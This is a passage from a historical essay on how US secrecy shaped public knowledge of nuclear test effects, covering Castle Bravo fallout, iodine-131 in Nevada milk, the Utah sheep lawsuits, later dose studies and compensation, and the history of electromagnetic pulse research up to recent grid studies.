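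The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that radiation may have aggravated. Some of the task force's doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions, but they had an obvious interest in that explanation.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and was working in London, learned of the Japanese findings from Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist from Osaka who had examined the boat. People generally assumed that a hydrogen bomb got most of its energy from fusion, which would leave relatively few fission products. The ash contained too many for that, so Rotblat inferred that fission had supplied much of Bravo's energy and that the bomb had produced far more fallout than people expected of a hydrogen bomb. He published the argument in the spring of 1955.

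Ralph Lapp, another veteran of the Manhattan Project, used only unclassified information to estimate that one bomb would endanger people across an ellipse of about 10,000 square miles downwind. He added that an attack with 28 bombs could cover the industrial heart of the United States, where 50 million people lived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), a newsletter dated February 28, summarizes his article in that month's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

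About a week later, on February 15, the Commission released its own figures. Strauss described a cigar-shaped area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. Within it, some 7,000 square miles were so contaminated that survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. In the first 36 hours, exposure on Rongelap atoll ranged from 150 roentgens in the south, where the villagers were, to 2,300 in the northwest. Most villagers would probably have died if they had been fishing on the northern islands that day.

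Lapp's figure was about 40 percent higher than the Commission's, which is close for a quantity nobody had measured properly. The Commission had readings from 25 points on five atolls and calculated the rest. Its 7,000 square miles is roughly the area of an ellipse with the dimensions Strauss gave. Government scientists produced three very different maps from the same readings. Kunkle and Ristvet favor the widest because it best matches what oceanographers measured at sea after a later test, so Lapp's figure may have been at least as accurate as the Commission's.

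The official report was much less convincing on strontium-90. It called the Commission's measurements "reassuring" and claimed that the amount in the soil would have to increase thousands of times before anyone noticed an effect. Eighteen months earlier, the scientists at RAND had said they did not know what dose would do damage. Sunshine had collected some data since then, but the report did not explain how the Commission had become so confident. It gave similar assurances about iodine-131 and the smaller tests in Nevada.

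### Eleven months without figures

The Commission knew how serious fallout was before February 1955. Within a week of the Bravo test, task force scientists had drawn a map showing heavy fallout from the stratospheric cloud over the inhabited atolls. On April 2 a general briefed the Commission's advisers on the cause of the fallout. The National Security Archive describes a 1954 model that laid Bravo's fallout pattern over the northeastern United States, so officials could see what a similar bomb would do there.

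Civil defense planners needed this information to decide whether people should flee or take shelter. The Federal Civil Defense Administration recommended evacuating the centers of target cities when an attack was approaching. Without a fallout map, a planner could have moved evacuees out of range of the blast and into a lethal area a hundred miles downwind. The figures released in February were useful to ordinary households and contained nothing about how to build a bomb. The first floor of a wooden house would halve the exposure, a basement would cut it to about a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth to about one five-thousandth.

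One reason for the government's silence was to keep the Soviet Union from learning about the bombs. This was a serious reason to withhold the composition of the ash, since Rotblat showed how much a physicist could infer about the bomb from it. But once the Japanese results were published, refusing to discuss them withheld the information only from people who had not read them. The size of the contaminated area revealed much less about the bomb, and Lapp estimated it without any official data. The Soviet Union had also tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

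Officials could also say that their work was unfinished. On December 17, 1954, Strauss said the Commission's staff was studying fallout and he hoped to publish information later. The scientists did disagree about the fallout pattern, and they had no good measurements over open ocean until May 1954. But even the Commission's eventual figures rested partly on calculation, and it could have given a rough but accurate warning in April that fallout could kill people more than a hundred miles downwind.

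The diplomatic records suggest that embarrassment mattered at least as much. In May the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy received a report that some of the fishermen might not recover, with a request to keep it quiet because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". In July, when a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. India's prime minister had called for a halt to testing, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed. A frank account of fallout would have strengthened the case for a halt.

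Lapp's article probably did no more than make further delay harder. The Commission released its information days after the article appeared, but Strauss had already promised information in December, and the White House said that Eisenhower approved the release to stress the need for disarmament and to show Americans how to protect themselves.

The Marshall Islanders waited much longer for measurements from their own islands. In the week after Bravo, a boy named Tony de Brum watched a Navy ship arrive at Likiep Atoll to take soil and water samples. In May 1979 de Brum, by then a senator in the Marshall Islands, formally asked the US government for the results. Officials replied that the available data contained none. Kunkle and Ristvet later found the results in the task force's safety report and blamed "inexperience and poor scholarship", not classification, for the officials' answer. But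 by the dates they give, the government declassified that part of the report only in June 1979, a month after de Brum's request.

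## Fallout from the Nevada tests: sheep, milk and the 1997 dose estimates

From January 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission also tested bombs in Nevada, upwind of ranches and dairy farms. These bombs were far smaller than Castle Bravo, and nobody downwind received a dose like those on Rongelap. The main danger was iodine-131, which reached children through fresh milk. The Commission judged safety mostly by outdoor gamma radiation, which seemed low in most towns. One of its own scientists challenged this view in 1963, but the government did not publish a nationwide estimate of iodine-131 doses until 1997.

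### From pasture to thyroid

Iodine-131 settles on grass. A cow grazes over a wide area every day and passes some of the iodine into her milk. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make its hormones and absorbs the radioactive kind along with the ordinary kind. A child's thyroid receives a much larger dose than an adult's from the same glass of milk because the radiation is concentrated in a much smaller gland.

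Harold Knapp, who worked in the Commission's Fallout Studies Branch, put numbers on this path using measurements from the 1962 tests. Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, found that iodine in milk peaked about four days after the fallout landed and then halved roughly every five days. He assumed an infant with a two-gram thyroid who drank a liter a day, and that 30 percent of the iodine reached the gland. Milk that peaked at 200,000 picocuries per liter would then give the thyroid about 34 rads. (The picocurie measures radioactivity. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for gamma rays it is close to the roentgen.)

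He also showed why even careful monitors with gamma detectors could miss the problem. An infant's thyroid might receive 50 to 250 times as much radiation from milk as from fallout on the ground. Four days after a test, local milk could contain 1,000 to 5,000 picocuries per liter even where field instruments could not distinguish the fallout from natural background radiation.

### Fogged film

Employees of Eastman Kodak were probably the first people outside the weapons program to notice distant fallout. In 1945 they found dark spots on unused X-ray film. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced the spots to packing material from an Indiana mill more than 1,000 miles from the Trinity test. River water had carried fission products into the material at the mill. Webb published his explanation in 1949.

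Soon after testing began in Nevada, radioactive snow fell near Kodak's plant in Rochester, New York, and the company complained. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to give film manufacturers advance notice of tests and forecasts of where the fallout would go. The arrangement attracted wide attention only in 1997, when senators contrasted it with the treatment of families who drank contaminated milk.

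The Commission's arrangement with film manufacturers shows that it could warn civilians about fallout without revealing weapons secrets. Dairy farmers had no such arrangement, and in March 1963 Knapp was still recommending that monitors tell the owners of cows when their milk might be contaminated. The comparison is a little unfair, since traces of fallout that are harmless to people can spoil film, and the Commission had no reason to think Rochester was in danger.

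### The sheep of 1953

In the spring of 1953 the Commission exploded eleven devices in Nevada. Two of them, Nancy on March 24 and Harry on May 19, dropped the most fallout on the ranges where ranchers from Cedar City, Utah, were grazing about 11,700 sheep. That spring and summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died.

Government veterinarians arrived in June, after the owners had disposed of the carcasses, and examined surviving sheep. Robert Veenstra of the Army and Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under contract to the Commission, both concluded that radiation had at least contributed to the losses. Thompsett thought the sores on the sheep matched those on cattle burned by fallout from Trinity. According to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015), the Commission immediately classified the first veterinary reports and did not give them to the sheep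 owners or county officials. It was reluctant to pay for the sheep because paying would set a precedent for later claims.

After further studies, the Commission announced in January 1954 that radiation had played no part in the deaths. The owners sued the following year. *Local Sheep Raisers File Suit With Govt. for Loss*, an article in a local newspaper, reported five suits with claims totaling $176,964. That was trivial compared with the cost of testing, so the worry about precedent is easy to believe.

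Judge Sherman Christensen tried one family's case as a test case for all of them. In his first decision, *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), he found that the Commission had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. But he ruled for the government. Its experts had testified that the dose was too low to do harm, two of the three veterinarians who first suspected radiation had apparently changed their minds, and there was evidence that the herders and their horses and dogs had been unaffected. Thompsett had described burns on another family's horses, but neither side called him at the trial.

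### Fraud on the court

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed documents the ranchers had never seen, and the ranchers returned to the same judge. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1982) set aside his own judgment because he found that government representatives had committed fraud on the court.

The most important document was a 1952 report by Leo Bustad on sheep at Hanford, the Commission's plutonium plant in Washington State, where scientists had been feeding the animals iodine-131 since about 1950. Bustad described lambs born dead, undersized or too weak to stand, and ewes with too little milk. A veterinarian in Utah described the dying lambs of 1953 in very similar terms. The government cited Bustad's report only in footnotes to its published findings, and stated that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments. Bustad published a full account in 1957,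 a year after the ranchers lost their case.

Christensen also found that Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped prepare the defense, had pressed the dissenters to recant. Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing his original opinion and asked him to sign it. When the ranchers' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone on the investigation had disagreed with its report, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed. The judge called this answer evasive and untrue.

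The dose estimate had a similar problem. The government told the court in 1956 that no herd could have received more than 5 roentgens. Christensen found that information in the Commission's own staff report, read in context, pointed to 30 to 100 roentgens or more. The report gave a reading from the backs of surviving sheep but omitted that it was taken 26 days after the exposure, when most of the radioactivity would have decayed.

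None of this proves that fallout killed the sheep. The Hanford ewes ate measured amounts of iodine, some for more than a year, but nobody knows how much the Utah ewes ate. Two scientists who recalculated the doses for the 1982 hearing reached conclusions close to the government's original position, but Knapp, who had recalculated them for Congress, concluded that fallout was clearly responsible. Christensen left the question for a new trial and said he had found "no centralized planning in high places".

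The new trial never took place. The government appealed, and in 1983 a panel under Chief Judge Seth of the Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling. The full court confirmed the reversal in 1985, holding that fraud on the court means corrupting the judicial process itself, and that false statements or withheld evidence by one side are not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Christensen's detailed account of the documents and letters no longer had legal effect, but it remained the best record of what the Commission knew.

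Classification accounts for only part of this history. By January 1955 the ranchers' lawyers had obtained Veenstra's and Thompsett's first reports from the Commission's Las Vegas office, so secrecy kept those reports from them for less than two years. The conduct of the people defending the lawsuit hurt the ranchers more. Still, the ranchers were suing an agency with, in Christensen's words, "a virtual monopoly of knowledge", and could find few independent experts to tell them that a footnote about lambs mattered.

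### Knapp's estimate

The sheep dispute should have raised a question about children, because the Commission knew from Hanford that iodine-131 could harm grazing animals and their young. Yet *Estimated Thyroid Irradiation of Utah Infants Due to Nuclear Tests in Nevada* (Mays, 1963) reports that nobody measured iodine-131 in milk or people during the earlier Nevada tests. It could not be measured later because it had decayed by the time anyone wanted the data.

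Knapp used the 1962 tests to estimate what had been missed. He compared outdoor gamma readings with iodine in milk at several places in Nevada and Utah, which gave a range of ratios between the two. He found evidence that milk in some rural areas east of Salt Lake City had reached 200,000 picocuries per liter or more. The highest level in the official monitors' samples was 9,000, but the monitors had often sampled too late or in too few places.

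He then applied the ratios to the Harry test of 1953. From a monitor's reading near St. George, Utah, he estimated that local milk had contained between 675,000 and 2.7 million picocuries per liter, enough to give an infant's thyroid between 76 and 380 rads. (The multipliers in his conclusions would give about 97 to 490.) His later version put the range at 120 to 440 rads. The Commission estimated that St. George had received only about 3 roentgens of external gamma radiation from all the tests up to 1955.

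The estimate had obvious weaknesses. Knapp applied a relation from 1962 to a different bomb in a different season. He also assumed that the infant drank a liter a day of milk from cows on contaminated grass, whereas a baby fed on canned milk would have received almost no dose. But others got similar answers. The Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, estimated 100 to 700 rads. Charles Mays of the University of Utah used a cruder method, based on radioactivity in the air, and got 68 rads, with an uncertainty factor of four.

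Knapp had sent a first report on radioiodine to Charles Dunham, head of the Commission's biology and medicine division, in a memorandum of September 13, 1962. By June 1963 he had moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, and submitted a longer paper. Gordon Dunning, deputy director of the Commission's operational safety division, answered with an 18-page memorandum. Dunning's superior first forwarded only the technical comments. Three days later he sent the complete memorandum and endorsed all of it (Woodruff, 1963, *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*), which suggests that some of Dunning's objections were not technical.

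The Commission appointed a committee, chaired by Wright Langham of Los Alamos, to review the paper. One of its members, Cyril Comar, had worked on the Commission's sheep investigation ten years earlier. On June 27, 1963, Knapp sent Dunham a reply to the criticisms and copied the whole committee. His superiors resisted his conclusions but did not suppress them for long. The Commission issued the paper as a technical report that year, and Congress printed it with the record of its August hearings on fallout. *Iodine-131 Fallout in Milk*, an article in *Nature*, soon extended Knapp's method.

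The resistance continued after publication. In 1965 the Public Health Service planned to examine about 2,000 schoolchildren in southwestern Utah for thyroid and dental abnormalities. Dunning (1965), in *PHS Studies in Utah*, told a senior colleague that trying to stop the work "might do more harm than good to the Commission". He had telephoned the Service to suggest better reasons for the study than fallout. He now proposed setting out the study's scientific errors more formally, hoping to avert a "fallout scare".

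Some of his scientific objections were fair. *Comments on "Environmental and Genetic Factors"*, apparently the reply he drafted but did not send, argued that 2,000 children were too few for firm conclusions and that researchers would have to trace families who had moved away. It was less fair in dismissing Knapp's estimate as the work of one individual without mentioning the higher figure from St. Louis. When University of Utah researchers re-examined much of the same group in the 1980s, they found more thyroid tumors among people with the highest estimated doses, although the number of tumors was small.

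### What was already public

The Commission did disclose that fallout contained iodine-131. In February 1955, Strauss named it as one of the two main internal hazards of fallout. But the accompanying report did not mention milk in its paragraphs on iodine, and the reassuring average it gave was for spring 1954, when the tests were in the Pacific. Dunning published an article in February 1956 on two ways to estimate thyroid doses from iodine in fallout, and in 1957 he showed Congress a map of external doses around the Nevada site. Arthur Wolff, one of the first veterinarians to examine the Utah sheep, suggested in print that milk might be a major route for iodine to reach people.

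The danger was hard to miss after October 1957, when a reactor fire at Windscale in England released iodine-131 and the British government openly banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. It set the limit at 100,000 picocuries per liter. If Knapp was right, milk around St. George in 1953 had contained roughly 7 to 27 times that much. Anyone with the British figures and a Nevada gamma reading could have made a rough version of his calculation in 1958.

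The St. Louis group did its own analysis of monitoring data that the Commission had published and concluded that fallout had been a medically unacceptable hazard to children in a number of communities who drank fresh local milk. Knapp's 1962 memorandum and Dunning's 1965 one were marked "official use only", which restricts circulation but is not classification. So by the early 1960s, classification explains little of the delay.

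Secrecy explains more of the delay in the early 1950s. Outsiders could not readily obtain the Hanford sheep results or learn of a test early enough to prepare. Even in 1963, Knapp was asking the Commission to give university scientists more notice so that they could calibrate their instruments. If a Utah laboratory had known in 1953 what Hanford knew about iodine, it might well have sampled milk after the Harry test. But nothing prevented the Commission from sampling milk itself. It had the sheep results, sent monitors to the towns, and could have bought milk at any dairy without revealing a secret. Its failure to do so seems mostly institutional, because the agency responsible for protecting people from the tests also wanted to continue them, and looking for iodine in milk could only make that harder.

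### The 1997 study

In January 1983 Congress ordered an estimate of the thyroid doses Americans had received from Nevada fallout. The National Cancer Institute produced the estimate and released it in 1997. The estimate covered 90 tests, which released nearly all the site's iodine-131.

The institute started with sheets of sticky film that the Commission had set out across the country in the 1950s to catch falling dust. It used the film readings and rainfall records to estimate how much iodine had landed in each county after each test, and calculated values for the areas between stations. It then estimated how much of that iodine cows had eaten, how much had passed into their milk, where dairies had shipped the milk, and how much of it people of different ages had drunk. Each step added uncertainty, including the first, because the film readings gave only total radioactivity and the institute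 had to infer the amount of iodine from them.

The roughly 160 million people then living in the country received an average dose of about 2 rads. In the most heavily exposed counties the average was 9 to 16 rads. Children received several times as much as adults, so some young milk drinkers in those counties probably received 50 rads or more. Many of these counties were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the Nevada site and far from the towns that had complained.

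An institute scientist later estimated that the fallout would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because both the doses and the effect of each rad of iodine-131 are uncertain. In a joint review in 1999, the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council accepted that the fallout had probably caused some cancers, but considered the doses too uncertain to show whether it had caused any particular person's disease. They advised against routine screening because doctors would find many small tumors that would never have done harm.

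The study took fourteen years. Reconstructing 90 tests for more than 3,000 counties was slow work, but the institute had largely finished the calculations by the early 1990s. It released a summary in August 1997, after newspapers had reported the findings, and the full study that October. A Senate investigation the next year criticized the institute for managing the study slowly and failing to tell the public sooner. Classification is very unlikely to have caused the delay, since a civilian health agency held the results. The people exposed as small children were by then about 40 years old, and some had presumably developed thyroid cancer without knowing they had reason to be checked.

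### Newer maps and compensation

In 2023 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and several colleagues used historical wind records and modern atmospheric models to reconstruct fallout from Trinity and 93 Nevada tests. They calculated that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days and that the tests together left some in all 48 contiguous states. Their maps show where radioactive material landed, but not how much of it people drank. A National Cancer Institute study published in 2020 estimated that Trinity might have caused up to about 1,000 cancers in New Mexico, most of them among people living in a few counties near the test, though the estimate relied on guesses about many people's diets in 1945.

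People who believed that fallout had made them ill had little success in court. More than 1,100 sued, and a federal district court in Utah decided 24 of their cases as tests in *Allen v. United States* (1984). Ten of the 24 won. The appeals court overturned those awards in *Allen v. United States* (1987) because federal law protects the government from suits over policy choices, and the court ruled that the Commission's decisions about monitoring and warnings were such choices. Under that ruling, proof that fallout had caused a particular cancer would not have been enough to win.

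Congress then passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in listed parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona, without requiring them to prove the cause. The sheep owners got nothing. *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (Deseret News, November 1990) reported that the act's sponsor, Representative Wayne Owens, said Congress had not wanted to deal with the sheep.

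The program stopped taking claims in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment to $100,000 and extended eligibility to Idaho, New Mexico, the rest of Utah, and more of Nevada and Arizona. New Mexico's residents had waited 80 years for recognition of the Trinity test. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. Montana is still excluded, although its Meagher County had the highest average dose in the 1997 study.

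## Electromagnetic pulse: a wrong theory kept secret, and data withheld from power companies

Besides the fallout that made people ill, weapons tests produced an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that threatened equipment and anyone who depended on it. For several years, even physicists with security clearances misjudged the pulse from a high-altitude burst, partly because the accepted secret theory was badly wrong. After they corrected the theory, power companies still waited decades for official figures they could use for planning.

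### How a high burst produces a pulse

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of gamma rays that lasts less than a microsecond. Near the ground, dense air soon stops the rays, so the strongest electrical effects stay close to the explosion. When the explosion is at high altitude, the rays travel freely until they reach a layer of air about 20 to 40 kilometers up, where they knock electrons out of atoms. They can do this across hundreds of kilometers, so the electromagnetic pulse covers a wide area.

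The electrons first move away from the burst, but the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, and this sideways motion gives off radio waves. Because the gamma rays and the radio waves both travel at the speed of light, waves from electrons low in the layer join those arriving from above to form a single strong pulse lasting about a microsecond. A much slower pulse follows, lasting up to several minutes, as the bomb's debris and the air it has heated disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The slow pulse drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does.

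### A nuisance to the testers

Enrico Fermi expected a pulse at Trinity and calculated that it would resemble a large bolt of lightning striking nearby, according to the test's technical history, which Emanuelson quotes in *EMP History*. The staff shielded all the signal cables, many of them twice, and still lost many of their records. British testers blamed similar instrument failures in 1952 and 1953 on what they called "radioflash". Both teams treated the pulse as an obstacle to measuring the bomb. People recognized only around 1960 that it might endanger civilian and military systems, according to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter in the 1977 edition of the official handbook on nuclear weapons.

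That year the developers of the Minuteman missile wanted to know whether a nuclear attack could burn out the cables linking its launch sites. Conrad Longmire, a theorist, worked on the problem at Los Alamos while William Karzas and Richard Latter worked on it at RAND, as Longmire recalled in NBC Report (2004), an Army magazine on nuclear, biological and chemical defense. All three concluded that widespread burnout was unlikely, but that currents leaking into the cables could damage sensitive circuits. Secrecy did no obvious harm here, because the engineers sat on a committee with the three people who could answer their question. But they were asking about explosions near the missile sites, and a burst high above the atmosphere works differently.

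### The secret theory and the Yucca test

Hans Bethe wrote a classified theory of the high-altitude pulse in 1957. Emanuelson says Bethe extrapolated from explosions lower in the atmosphere and underestimated the pulse by a factor of more than a thousand. He adds that the government still keeps the paper secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure or see exactly where Bethe went wrong.

Shortly before the Pacific tests of 1958, Bethe warned in a secret appendix, *Detection of High Altitude Tests*, that nobody had any experimental evidence on nuclear explosions at great heights. He called some of his results "estimates rather than proper calculations" and wanted readers to treat all of them with caution until tests confirmed them. Censors have blacked out his paragraph on the electromagnetic signal in the declassified copy.

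The first test of the theory came on April 28, 1958, when the United States exploded a bomb hanging from a helium balloon over the Pacific, in a test called Yucca. Two island stations tried to photograph the pulse on oscilloscope screens. At one, several camera shutters failed to open, and the signal would have gone far off the screen anyway. The other recorded a signal "radically different from that expected". It first swung in the opposite direction from usual and consisted mostly of much higher frequencies.

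The testers suggested that the height of the explosion might have given the high frequencies an easier path to the instruments, a reasonable guess that left the theory intact. Emanuelson writes that specialists generally ignored the Yucca measurement until 1962 because it did not fit. Two much more powerful tests that summer might have forced them to reconsider, but apparently nobody managed to record the fast pulse from either one. The United States set off no high-altitude explosions between September 1958 and July 1962, so specialists had nothing to check the Yucca result against.

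### Starfish Prime

Late in the evening of July 8, 1962, Honolulu time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in space above Johnston Island, nearly 900 miles from Hawaii. The test, Starfish Prime, was part of a series meant to show whether such explosions would black out radar and radio, since a blackout might help an attacker get missiles past American defenses. The electromagnetic pulse overwhelmed the recording equipment, so the testers could not determine its strength or shape. Emanuelson blames Bethe's theory for such difficulties. If he is right, the theory misled physicists about the pulse and also kept them from measuring it when they had their best chance.

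In Honolulu some streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang. Emanuelson counts about 300 streetlights and mentions damage to a telephone company's microwave link. In 1967 the trade newspaper *Electronic News* described circuit breakers "blowing like popcorn", but the local power company had reported nothing of the kind. Rabinowitz, in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* (1987), puts the loss at 1 to 3 percent of the streetlights on Oahu and attributes it to a few dozen fuses at most, which were easy to restore. The damage was minor, but any damage at that distance was surprising.

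Two further tests that autumn gave fairly good recordings. In 1963 John Malik, who had measured many tests for Los Alamos, showed the recordings to Longmire, who was lecturing on EMP at an Air Force laboratory. Longmire noticed that the pulse lasted about as long as an electron would take to circle in the Earth's magnetic field. Within a few hours he worked out that the field was bending the electrons' paths and that their signals added up. Latter and Karzas objected strongly at first, but agreed after thinking about it overnight.

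Sources disagree about who deserves the credit. *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms* (Morrow-Jones, 2019), a report for the Defense Department, states that Karzas and Latter estimated the new signal before the 1962 tests, and cites an article they published that June. But the summary of their earlier RAND memorandum of the same title, *Electromagnetic Radiation from a Nuclear Explosion in Space* (Karzas and Latter, 1961), describes a different process, in which gamma rays knock electrons out of the bomb or a shield around it and the positive charge left behind pulls them back. The summary does not mention the Earth's magnetic field. So they had predicted a high-frequency signal from an explosion in space, but apparently not the one that put out the streetlights. That would also explain their objections in 1963. Longmire was recalling his own role forty years later,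 but the 1961 summary is consistent with his account.

Karzas and Latter helped make the correct theory public. They set it out in a RAND memorandum, *Detection of the Electromagnetic Radiation from Nuclear Explosions in Space* (Karzas and Latter, 1964), and in a physics journal the following March. But Longmire's lectures stayed secret. In *Reminiscences of High-Power Electromagnetics*, Baum (2007) recalls proofreading them as a young Air Force officer and wishes that the government would release them.

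### Whether open review would have caught the error

Bethe's mistake lasted about six years, but secrecy may not be the reason. A Soviet physicist made a mistake about the same subject in the open, and it lasted almost as long. Secrecy did mean that few people could read Bethe's paper and fewer still could compare it with a measurement.

Kompaneets (1958), in *Radio Emission from an Atomic Explosion*, argued that a bomb emits more gamma rays in some directions than others, and that this imbalance sets up a current in the air, which gives off radio waves. An English translation appeared in June 1959. Five years later Gilinsky (1964), in *The Kompaneets Model for Radio Emission from a Nuclear Explosion*, another RAND memorandum, showed that some of the approximations were wrong. Kompaneets had left out the important first half-cycle of the signal, so he got its initial direction wrong. Gilinsky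 found this by redoing the calculation, which any capable physicist could have done in 1959.

Publishing a paper does not ensure that anyone will check it, particularly when few readers work on the problem. But the comparison is not a fair test of open science, because the measurements were secret in both cases. Emanuelson notes that the people who trusted Kompaneets's theory had not seen the classified data. A published recording from an ordinary test might have exposed the error at once by showing which way the signal first swung.

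The Yucca recording is more likely to have been put to use if it had been public. Many physicists outside the weapons program knew how electrons move in the Earth's magnetic field, and the discovery of natural radiation belts around the planet had drawn attention to the subject in 1958. One of them might have seen that year what Longmire saw in 1963. But Longmire had a clearance and worked at the same laboratory as Malik. He writes that Malik told him about the pre-1960 measurements and showed him many signals from explosions on or near the ground, but he does not mention Yucca. The secrecy rules would presumably have let him see that recording if anyone had thought it important. Secrecy reduced the number of people who might have noticed the anomaly, but the people who had access to the recording did not pursue it either.

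### The satellites

Scientists could study another side effect of Starfish Prime openly. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, and they damaged satellites that passed through it. Three small tests over the South Atlantic in 1958 had created such belts on purpose, and the government published the results in 1959. Those belts were weak and lasted only weeks. In the Los Alamos review *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, Hoerlin (1976) calls the intensity and long life of the Starfish belt "unexpected". About a tenth of its electrons remained after a year.

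The electrons wore out the satellites' solar cells. Ariel, a joint American and British satellite, began working only intermittently four days after the explosion. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on August 2, and the research satellite Traac failed about ten days later. Hoerlin lists only these three as damaged. The physicist Edward Conrad, writing in NBC Report, counts eight damaged satellites among 21 that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, says the explosion damaged at least a third of 24, or at least eight. According to Conrad, neither American intelligence agencies nor the Soviet Union released information about the other 13, so the true number may be higher.

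The earlier publication had not prevented the surprise, but people quickly recognized what had happened. The government had announced the time and place of the test, and the satellites' operators could see their power failing. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, helped to measure the belt, and researchers argued in print about how many electrons it contained. Nobody outside the weapons program could argue about the fast pulse in the same way.

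### Doubters without data

At first the government had a reason to discuss the pulse openly. The pulse could be used to detect nuclear tests, so American negotiators had to raise it with the Soviet Union during the test-ban talks. Baum describes the reasoning at the time as "if we were to tell them, we might as well tell everybody". But Robert Pfeffer, an Army physicist, writes in NBC Report that few open articles appeared between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, because specialists had realized that the pulse could be used as a weapon.

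The program became more open again in 1978, with a conference and a special issue of two engineering journals. Specialists could now describe the theory and their test methods, but not the effects on real military systems. Baum says they wanted the Soviet Union to know that the United States was protecting its missiles and aircraft. A wider scientific audience learned of the problem in 1981, when the journalist William Broad published three articles in *Science*.

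The first of them, *Nuclear pulse. I* (1981), gives a reason for the late alarm that is unrelated to secrecy. In 1962 most communications equipment used vacuum tubes and electromechanical parts, which were about ten million times as resistant to the pulse as the integrated circuits that came later. A telephone engineer who had seen all the secret data in 1962 might reasonably have decided to do nothing. The danger grew as companies replaced this equipment with electronics.

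By the 1980s some outside scientists thought the specialists were exaggerating. Mario Rabinowitz of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, argued that the pulse was no more harmful to the grid than lightning. He calculated that if the commonly quoted peak strength applied to the whole country, the pulse would contain more energy than the gamma rays that produced it. This was a fair objection to accounts that applied the peak from coast to coast, since the pulse is much weaker in most places, but it does not show that the peak itself was wrong.

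Rabinowitz also thought it highly unlikely that so many separate electrons would radiate in step. Emanuelson considers this the doubters' main mistake, because the gamma rays set the electrons moving almost simultaneously. Longmire (1986), in *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory*, had already shown in a simple example that adding up the waves from individual electrons gave exactly the same result as the standard theory. Longmire complained that no amount of reasoning would quiet some critics, who hinted that the specialists were protecting their jobs.

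Longmire put the most persuasive evidence, a comparison of the theory with the 1962 recordings, in a classified companion report. Three organizations had divided the work to guard against bias. Los Alamos supplied the gamma-ray figures, Longmire's company calculated the pulse, and another contractor compared the result with the measurements. An engineer without a security clearance could read about these precautions but could not see how well the calculations matched the measurements. Secrecy did not cause Rabinowitz's mistake about the electrons, since he could have found it without secret data, but it left him and others free to suspect that the evidence was weak.

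### Figures for the power companies

The slow pulse matters most for long transmission lines, and insiders had less information about it to withhold. Longmire wrote in 2004 that they had only limited data from 1962 and some crude calculations, and that the Defense Department had stopped work on better computer models in the mid-1990s. Palmer Dyal, who had led the magnetic measurements of Starfish Prime, kept the tapes in his garage for four decades. A Defense Department agency eventually asked him to analyze them, and he published the data in 2006. Boatman reports that in 2022 Livermore physicists presented the first three-dimensional simulation to reproduce those measurements from basic physics.

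Congress had meanwhile set up the EMP Commission in its defense act for 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*, the commission concluded in 2004 that an attack could cause widespread and lasting damage to unprotected electronics. In 2008 it added that government and industry could reduce the danger at modest cost.

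To test equipment, an engineer needs a waveform, a curve that shows the pulse's strength over time. The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017) explains that the military had worked out worst-case waveforms for its own purposes, but these "are not available for commercial use". The commission made its own for the slow pulse, using measurements from two Soviet tests in 1962. American utilities got a planning figure based on Soviet data because their own government would not share its version. Even the commission's unclassified work came out slowly. The commission finished gathering information in June 2017, but Pentagon reviewers did not clear one of its staff reports, EMP Commission (2018), until July 2018.

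In March 2019 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to share data on EMP with private companies and told the Energy Department to produce benchmarks. A month later EPRI published a three-year study. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* summarizes the findings. A high-altitude explosion could damage electronics over a large area and black out a region, but EPRI found no support for predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. It expected little damage to large transformers, which are slow to replace. Recovery would take about as long as after other major blackouts if companies had already protected their equipment against the fast pulse. EPRI also said it did not know how damaged relays, the devices that disconnect faulty parts of the grid, would behave, or what the long-term effects of damage to power station controls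 would be.

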